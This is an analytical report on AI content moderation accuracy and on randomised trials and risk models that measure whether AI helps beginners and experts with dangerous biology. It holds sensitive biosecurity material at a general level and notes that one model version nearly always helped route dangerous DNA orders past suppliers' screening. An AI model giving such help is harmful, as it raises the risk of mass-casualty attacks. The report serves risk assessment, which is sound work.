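The mistakes may also differ in severity. A moderator who wrongly deletes holiday photographs does much less damage than one who overlooks death threats, even if both are wrong 2% of the time. Who the mistakes affect also matters. Levi and colleagues' models did worse on non-English videos, and the classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested did particularly badly in non-European languages. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but a system that can process a language may still judge content in it poorly.

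### One mistake repeated everywhere

A single model tends to repeat the same mistake, while a thousand moderators will misread a rule in many different ways. Suppose 50,000 people post the same news photograph, which the rules allow. If moderators judge each copy independently and are wrong 2% of the time, they remove about 1,000 copies, and the photograph remains easy to find. A model that treats identical copies the same way removes either all of them or none. If it has a 2% chance of misjudging the photograph, the expected number of wrongful removals is also 1,000, but a misjudgment would leave no copies on the platform.

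Automation can also spread a human mistake. In a case the Oversight Board decided in 2022, Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of images that its software removes automatically. The Board found that 215 people had appealed these removals and 98% had won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

A second model may not catch such errors. Levi and colleagues tested six models from three companies, and all six misclassified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, alcohol or tobacco. In another case, however, all six correctly recognised a fictional serial killer whom the human reviewer had missed.

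Shared errors in automated moderation are at least easier to reverse. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Engineers can fix one piece of software in a day, but a misunderstanding among thousands of contractors may take months of retraining to correct. However, someone has to notice the error first, which is less likely if the platform has dismissed the people who would have noticed it.

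### When nobody would have reviewed the post

The 50 million decisions in the earlier example make AI look bad partly because the comparison leaves out 49 million posts that the human moderators never saw. If 1% of all posts break the rules, and reviewers of either kind are wrong about 2% of forbidden posts and 2% of allowed ones, the full comparison is:

| | Forbidden posts left up | Allowed posts removed |
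|---|---|---|
| People check 1 million posts, nobody checks the rest | 490,200 | 19,800 |
| AI checks all 50 million | 10,000 | 990,000 |

AI makes nearly twice as many mistakes in total but leaves up 98% fewer forbidden posts. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a statistical method for comparing people, AI and people who use AI, shows how to weigh the two:

risk = missed cases + *ℓ* × false alarms

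Here *ℓ* is how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. In the example, AI does less harm if *ℓ* is below about 0.5, that is, if leaving up a forbidden post is more than twice as bad as removing an allowed one. Many people would accept that weighting for credible threats of violence but not for mild insults. The advantage of checking everything is smaller in practice because platforms send moderators posts that users or software have already flagged.

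No review is a realistic baseline for much of what people post. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months after they were posted, and users may have deleted some of the rest themselves. Hateful tweets with many early reactions were no more likely to disappear than those with few. Meta says one of its new systems stops 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that none of its review teams had caught. It makes little difference how accurate a human reviewer would have been on those attempts.

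AI can also assist moderators rather than replace them, by choosing which posts they review. Although the classifiers were poor at deciding what was hateful, they put about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of their rankings. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who started at the top, with three people checking each tweet at 100 tweets an hour. With the number of moderators X reported in 2023, this would prevent about a quarter of users' engagement with hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% in English would cost about $66 million, or 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. They assumed that moderators act soon after a tweet appears and judge it correctly.

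### Comparing without an agreed answer

*MARIA*, a comparison method from Chen and colleagues, uses three kinds of evidence that do not require an agreed right answer. Predictability is whether a system gives the same answer when evaluators repeat or reword a question. Capability includes how often the system agrees with human reviewers, how fast it works and whether it treats groups differently. "Interaction dominance" is tested by having two systems compete in games, such as trying to persuade each other.

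The researchers tried the first two on the application reviews described earlier but gave no figures for the results. Both human and AI reviewers were consistent, but the humans agreed with the AI less than with each other. The AI reviewer was slightly more sensitive to rewording, and there were signs that it might favour large suppliers.

Moderation exposes several weaknesses in this approach. A model that labels the caffeine video as a drugs video every time is perfectly consistent, so judging models by predictability rewards the shared errors described above. The games have little to do with judging posts. The case study also assumes that the existing process carries a tolerable risk, which is hard to defend if that process leaves most hateful posts online. Its assumption that the AI system has not learned to copy the faults in past decisions is doubtful too, because platforms have strong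 reasons to train models on their moderators' old decisions.

Agreement is more useful, as long as it is compared with how often people agree with each other. If two trained moderators give the same answer on 85% of difficult posts, a model that agrees with each of them 84% of the time does so almost as often as another moderator would. But two models that both reach 84% could make very different mistakes.

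*MARIA* counts one system as better than another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the two are "incomparable". If the measures are missed videos and false alarms, Gemini and the professional reviewers in the advertising study are incomparable, but a platform still has to choose one of them, and to do that it needs a value for *ℓ*.

Chen and colleagues also suggest saving scarce expert checks for critical cases in which people and AI disagree. This works particularly well for moderation, where most decisions are simply to keep or remove a post. When a moderator and an AI system make the same decision, they are either both right or both wrong, so the difference between their error rates depends entirely on the posts they disagree about. Suppose they disagree on 5% of posts, and specialists who check a random sample of these side with AI 60% of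 the time. The AI system's error rate is then lower by:

5% × (60% − 40%) = 1 percentage point

The specialists would never have to estimate either error rate on its own, but they would never see posts on which the moderator and the AI system make the same mistake, such as a complaint about racism that both remove as hateful.

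## Does AI help beginners do dangerous biology beyond what the internet already allows?

The usual fear in biology is that AI will assist a person, rather than replace one as content moderation systems often do. Long before chatbots, anyone with an internet connection could read virology papers and watch videos of laboratory techniques. AI therefore makes beginners more dangerous only if it gets them further than those sources would have.

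Researchers can test this with a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might all pick AI and do better because of their motivation. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference in performance too large for chance to explain probably comes from AI.

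RAND published an early comparison of this kind in January 2024. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had 36 people work in small teams on plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts graded how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference. Teams with one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly lower. The models sometimes refused to help, and a written plan can't show whether the team could carry it out.

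### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 beginners did the laboratory work themselves. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. No participant in the trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so as a group they probably knew more biology than the general public.

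Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in research. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

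The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Active Site blocked AI tools for the internet group, including AI summaries in search engines, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. In a final survey, 4 of the 76 admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

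The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (*P* = 0.759).

AI looked more useful on some of the other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*P* = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). However, that comparison excludes people who dropped out, and one significant result is weak evidence when researchers have tested several tasks.

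Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. At 21 of the 22 steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the comparison group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step must already have completed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for this gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

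Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, and AI would have looked better than the internet alone. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

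The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, biology experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of forecasting, expected 12% and 27%. With only five finishers in the internet group, about 13 people in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be significant on the usual test.

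Hong and colleagues later calculated how likely their trial was to detect a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore concludes, with "some confidence", only that there was no large effect.

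The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one model, which estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all, and an effect much above two and a half times is unlikely. The estimate is less reliable than a result from the main measure would have been, because the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished. It also assumes that success at one task is evidence of AI's effect on another.

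The internet group's results can also serve as a human baseline for later trials. In an account published by METR (2026), which tests AI models, one of the trial's authors writes that experts had disagreed widely about what beginners could do unaided. The trial now gives them success rates of 6.6% for the core tasks and 55.3% for growing cells. The small effect of AI surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

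Even a large gain in skill would not raise the risk by the same factor. Respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful.

Participants in the trial had some advantages over an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But participants had 156 hours in all and could not study the techniques at home, while an attacker might spend a year on the work.

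Participants may also have used AI badly. According to METR's account, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model might have been able to see from one what had gone wrong with an experiment. If people get better at using AI, or if companies build better tools around it, the trial will have understated what the same models can do for a beginner. But the data contain little evidence that poor use held participants back, since those who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

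### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the beginners' lack of manual skill explained the trial's result at most partly. If the models already had the necessary knowledge and only manual skill was missing, better models would not help much. The team, from RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, read the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, assembling pieces of DNA.

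Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and decide on a suitable method. According to the trial's original records, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials, yet only 12 completed the task. That made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested materials that were wrong for the task, and the notebooks showed that some of them then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted the group according to what each person used in their last attempt:

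| Stage reached in the DNA task | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were therefore following a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. The other 17 had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the 21% success rate that the original count implied.

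If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who actually had one, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how many of the others would have failed even with a workable plan. Seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed, so practical skill also remained an obstacle.

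The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently got this task's materials wrong. The beginners may also be partly at fault, because they did not always give a model the information it needed, and the models of mid-2025 performed badly on poorly written questions. AI users did worse than internet users on only one of the 22 steps, the final stage of this task.

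Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and they are much less easily confused by bad questions. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think a new trial could find a larger effect, but they tested the new models' answers, not a new group of beginners. Better advice would leave fewer people with unworkable plans, but some of the people it helped would then fail at the next stage.

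### Larger gains at a computer

AI helps beginners much more when they only have to answer questions or write code. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of tasks. "Dual-use" means that the same knowledge can be used for medicine or for a weapon, and "in silico" means on a computer. The models were from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so newer AI can't explain the difference in results.

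The study had two groups of beginners, all of whom could use the internet. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

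After adjustment for differences between people and questions, AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without AI. The improvement is large, though beginners with AI still got about five out of six questions wrong.

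Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight sets of tasks, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them. One of these was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical problems in virology experiments. Beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while expert virologists with the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, beginners scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31.0%. On a test of molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and beginners with AI scored 25.3%.

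Each VCT question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one, so the experts' score of 22.2% does not mean that virologists are wrong about their work four times out of five. Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 3% with five, so the beginners without AI may have done little better than guess. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask a colleague. With a day to spend or a colleague to ask, they might well have beaten the beginners who had AI.

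AI alone often did better than beginners who used it. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the assisted beginners' score. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred more to AI tended to score higher. Beginners would often have done best on such questions by copying the AI's answer, which isn't possible in hands-on laboratory work.

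*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. This fits the two headline results, but the recount of the DNA task complicates it, because many beginners with AI failed to choose the materials, which required only analysis. Hong and colleagues offer another explanation. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. In a laboratory, beginners have to identify the problem before they can ask about it, and they may not notice when the answer is wrong.

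Evidence from the British government falls between the two studies. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models now outperform experts with PhDs at writing such procedures and solving laboratory problems.

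The fivefold figure applies only to written procedures. AISI also reported that beginners with access to AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But some of Active Site's participants succeeded at such tasks with the internet alone, so without results from a similar group that had no AI, we can't tell how much the AI helped.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people who doubt that AI will help beginners make weapons base their argument on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn mainly by practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe how to do something, but its user still has to practise.

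Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They and their co-authors at SecureBio have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They estimate that a beginner can learn the basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures takes weeks to months, and adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years. Diagnosing an undocumented failure can take years of experience.

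They mainly argue that the simplest route to a dangerous result needs only skills that are quick to learn. Expert judgement is hard to acquire, but an attacker may never need it. As evidence that basic skills are within reach, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. These figures are weaker evidence about a lone beginner than they seem, because nearly all of those students had teachers, equipment and classmates.

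The best-known case for the opposing view comes from historians and political scientists who study weapons programmes. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even programmes with trained scientists and government money struggled, because much of the necessary expertise belonged to teams and was hard to transfer. Critics of the newer argument add that written instructions never quite fit another laboratory, because the water, equipment and supplies differ and someone has to adapt the procedure. If they are right, even an attacker with perfect instructions needs some of the judgement that takes years to learn.

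Both sides can find support in the Active Site trial. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. That favours SecureBio's view of basic skills. But over 93% of each group failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory ready for them. The recount weakens the evidence from those failures, since many people failed at the DNA task before manual skill could matter. Neither the trial nor the recount shows which skills a real weapon would require, because the participants worked on a harmless substitute.

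The dispute is also separate from the question of what AI adds. If beginners can learn laboratory skills from videos, the absolute risk is higher than many people assumed, but that was already true before chatbots. AI adds to the risk only if it supplies something beginners still lacked, such as a correct plan or quick help when an experiment fails. Jia and colleagues leave AI's effect on these barriers to a later article.

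Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, make the stronger claim that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons, and that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier gives a false sense of security. They support this with examples of what the models will explain, but such examples can't show how many beginners would succeed with or without the guidance.

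Automated laboratories could make part of the argument obsolete. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment, so the person making the request needs much less practical skill. But skilled people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals, and did not test whether a beginner could do anything dangerous.

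### Trials with the models of 2026

Laboratory trials take much longer than AI companies take to release new models. According to METR's account, the Active Site trial needed a team of four for more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The account's author proposes running a large trial about twice a year, with faster tests of individual models in between.

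Scores on the faster tests have risen a lot since. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better on the VCT than 94% of the virologists who took it, even on questions in their own specialties. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship model a score of about 61%, excluding questions it refused to answer, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. When o3 came out, a similar lead over experts did not translate into laboratory success for beginners, so the new score alone is weak evidence that it would now.

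Few trials have given beginners 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small one, in which beginners used either the company's new model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could be used as a weapon. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to succeed in a laboratory. Beginners who used Beam scored lower than those who used Kimi K3, and fewer of them produced a plan that earned any points.

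Reflection ran the trial to estimate how much Beam's release would add to the risk, so its baseline was Kimi K3, a model that people could already use. The result suggests that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 offers. Beginners with either model might still have done far better than beginners with only the internet, but the trial had no internet-only group. It also involved no laboratory work, though Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

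How much AI helps beginners also depends on whether it will answer them. Active Site's participants used models with the filters off, so members of the public might have got less help from the same models. The filters of the time may not have made much difference, since 89.6% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. More recent safeguards can be much stricter. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help getting dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks, and every version with the full public safeguards refused every time. An early version without the outer filters refused only 2.1% of requests, and OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it.

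## Does help for experts or help for beginners add more biological risk?

A trial can show how much AI improves a person's chance of success, but the added danger also depends on how many people try and how much harm they do when they succeed, and beginners and experts differ on both. In this section, an expert is usually someone with a PhD in biology, although the studies define the term differently.

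### Attempts, success and harm

The calculation that Anterola and colleagues use for types of attack also works for groups of people:

expected harm = Σ (*N* × *p* × *h*)

For each group, *N* is the number of attempts its members make in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a successful attempt. The symbol Σ means the results for all groups are added together.

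Uplift trials measure the change in *p*, and usually only for the technical part of an attack. They can't measure *N* or *h*, because the volunteers mean no harm and the tasks are harmless.

Suppose beginners make 100 attempts a year and experts make five:

| | Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Added incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 100 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| Experts | 5 | 10% | 13% | 0.15 |

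AI triples the beginners' chance of success and raises the experts' by less than a third, yet the two groups add similar numbers of incidents, 0.2 for beginners and 0.15 for experts. If an expert's success does ten times as much harm as a beginner's, the experts' added incidents do as much harm as 1.5 beginner incidents. The experts add more harm than the beginners whenever an expert's success is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a beginner's.

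If news that chatbots can help also doubled the beginners' attempts to 200, beginners would add 0.5 incidents instead of 0.2. An uplift trial would not detect this difference.

Even the changes in *p* would be very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the experts' improvement, researchers would need about 1,800 experts with AI and 1,800 without it. To have the same chance with beginners, they would need about 7,800 beginners in each group.

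### The case for watching experts first

After the Active Site trial found no significant benefit for beginners, some critics objected that it had tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can often tell a good answer from a bad one, so they should be able to benefit from a better model before beginners can. By the time a trial shows beginners succeeding, experts may have had dangerous help for a long time, and a company that waited for that result before adding safeguards would add them too late.

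These critics worry most about people who have some training but are stuck on a particular problem. If a project has ten steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each one, the beginner would succeed about 0.1% of the time. If AI made one step certain, that would rise only to about 0.2%. A trained person with a 95% chance at each of the first nine steps but only 10% at the last would succeed about 6% of the time. If AI made the last step certain, that would rise to about 63%.

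The comparison changes if AI helps a little with every step. Raising the beginner's chance of success at each step from 50% to 70% would raise the overall chance from 0.1% to 2.8%, almost 30 times as high. Whether experts gain more therefore depends partly on whether AI solves a few hard problems or many ordinary ones.

Some past attackers were highly trained. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher whom investigators suspected of posting the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had hostile intent, members with graduate degrees and about $60 million to spend on weapons of mass destruction. It still failed to make a working biological weapon and turned to the nerve gas sarin. Its members' general scientific training was evidently not enough, so AI might help such a group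 by supplying more specific knowledge. But two cases are too few to show how often people have both the skill and the intent to attack.

### The case for watching beginners

The main reply is that beginners far outnumber experts. The United States has over 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have a PhD in biology. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, about 300 of them would have no biology PhD and 0.2 would have one. To pose the same total risk, the experts would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed, or do 1,500 times as much harm when they did.

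Experts may be more likely to try to cause an epidemic, because they know what is possible and have a better chance of success. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, assumes that 0.3 in a million biology PhDs would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.01 in a million among everyone else.

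Experts may not be the first to benefit from AI, because they already know much of the information a model can provide and beginners have more to gain. In Zhang and colleagues' study, beginners with AI often outscored experts who had only the internet. The study did not test experts with AI, so it cannot show which group gained more.

AI could also help experts first, even if most of the extra harm later came from beginners. Trials with experts would then be a useful early warning.

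Without waiting for beginners to succeed, Anthropic already treats several of its Claude models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company's assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work.

### Trials with trained biologists

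OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early study that compared 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience with 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five written tasks, which specialists graded for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 10.

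GPT-4 raised the PhDs' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. Only the PhDs had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain does not clearly support the case for watching experts. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of PhDs who had only the internet.

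Such studies remained rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial for only one of them, Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people in each group.

Anthropic has since published several trials with PhD-level biologists in its system cards, which describe how it tested a new model. In April 2026, Anthropic reported giving biologists with no weapons experience 16 hours to write a procedure for recreating a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any of which would have made the procedure fail.

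The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete procedure. Mythos Preview made 4.0 errors on average when it worked alone, so the biologists seem to have added little to its work.

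These groups were too small to rule out substantial success rates. Even if 22% of such biologists could write a working procedure with Mythos Preview, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 12 would do so. The results for older models are also puzzling, because people using Opus 4.5 made fewer errors (5.6) than those using its successor. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, which may explain some of the difference.

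Another ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders found no plan that was both likely to work and greatly helped by the model. Specialists in fields such as virology and biological defence consistently produced largely feasible plans with the model's help. This doesn't show that the specialists gained more from the model, because Anthropic believes such specialists could find a credible route without AI. They gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time.

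Anthropic also tested whether AI could make up for a lack of specialised knowledge by giving teams a beneficial task, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled at using language models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that with Claude Mythos 5, two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. Graders estimated that the work, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

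When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. AI may therefore have closed most of the gap between generalists and specialists, but no team worked without AI, so we don't know how wide the gap would have been. The generalists were new to plant disease but had PhDs in biology, so the result may not apply to people who have never run an experiment.

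Other results from the same tests suggest that the models help experts more. In its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that users with more expertise benefited more from the model, though non-experts also did significantly better than a group with only the internet. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their later work.

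Fewer independent trials have tested experts. In 2025, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked graduate-trained biologists to predict the dangers of a hypothetical organism they had not studied. Those who used a language model did slightly worse than the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model's false statements misled some of them.

No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts with hands-on laboratory work. Such a trial is difficult partly because experts vary so much. A recent PhD and a professor with 20 years of virology experience both count as experts, and in a small trial one group could easily end up with more of the professors. Researchers could avoid this by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, so that each person serves as their own baseline. Half of the experts would use AI on the first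 task and half on the second.

### The most malicious user as a baseline

Safety tests often measure what the most malicious user could do with a model. This is sensible for rare catastrophes, because one person among a hundred million could do all of the harm. Almost everyone who asks a chatbot about viruses is a student, a patient or a researcher, so we learn very little about the danger from studying the average user. A malicious user would also look for the model with the weakest safeguards and keep trying after a refusal, so a test with ordinary users could make the safeguards seem stronger than they are.

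But treating the result of such a test as the total risk assumes that every user is malicious. By Righetti's estimate, that assumption would overstate the number of yearly attempts among people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree by a factor of about 33 million.

A tester who makes several pessimistic assumptions at once can also end up imagining a very rare attacker, such as someone who is hostile, well trained, well funded and patient. If one in ten hostile people were well trained, one in ten well funded and one in ten patient, each independently of the others, only one in a thousand would be all three. Training and money often go together, so the figure would probably be higher.

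Patience may be the rarest of these qualities. Righetti used past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters to estimate how long people would keep working on such an attack. Of those who put in one month of work, he expects 32% to continue for at least three months and 8% for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help people who would otherwise give up after a few months. Early successes with AI's help might also persuade some of them to continue.

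### From test scores to expected deaths

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends analysing every stage between a model's answer and real harm, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, instead of concentrating on the model's biological knowledge. Righetti's report quantifies these stages for one kind of attack, in which up to five people acting on their own create a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

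He multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
2. the share who could make the virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who could also manage the practical side of an attack without being stopped
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that the release starts an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

In Righetti's main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can recreate an influenza virus from 1% to 11%, as measured in a three-month laboratory trial. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges considers satisfactory. Righetti assumes such a system would raise PhDs' laboratory success rate from 20% to 40% and everyone else's from 0.1% to 1%. He also assumes people without PhDs would become twice as likely to try.

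The number of people able to make a virus then rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises less steeply, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Expected deaths, averaged over many years, rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, though nearly all of those years would pass without an epidemic of this kind.

Multiplying Righetti's central values separately for each group shows where the risk comes from. The totals differ slightly from his because he used simulations.

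| Annual chance of an epidemic caused by | Current estimate | With the AI in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| All groups | 0.16% | 1.14% |

PhDs account for about three-quarters of the existing risk but only about an eighth of the increase. On these numbers, PhDs are the main concern today, but anyone deciding whether to release such an AI system should worry more about people without PhDs.

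That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, and the scenario starts from a large gain for people without PhDs. If AI made nobody more willing to try, PhDs would account for 23% of the increase. If willingness rose as Righetti assumes, but an epidemic started by a PhD killed ten times as many people as one started by anyone else, PhDs would account for about 59% of the added deaths. For every group, Righetti uses the same death toll and the same chance that a release starts an epidemic. The typical reviewer of his estimates thought this chance would differ between groups.

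The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters. Their median estimates were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. This agreement is less reassuring because they had read a draft of his reasoning first. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap at all. Righetti's own 90% range for the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to nearly 13%.

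Righetti also drew on a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), whose 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters had not seen his estimates. Their answers suggested that between 1 and 100 in a million biology PhDs would try in a year, far above the 0.3 in a million he settled on. He thought some had misunderstood the question, and he treated their answers as an upper limit.

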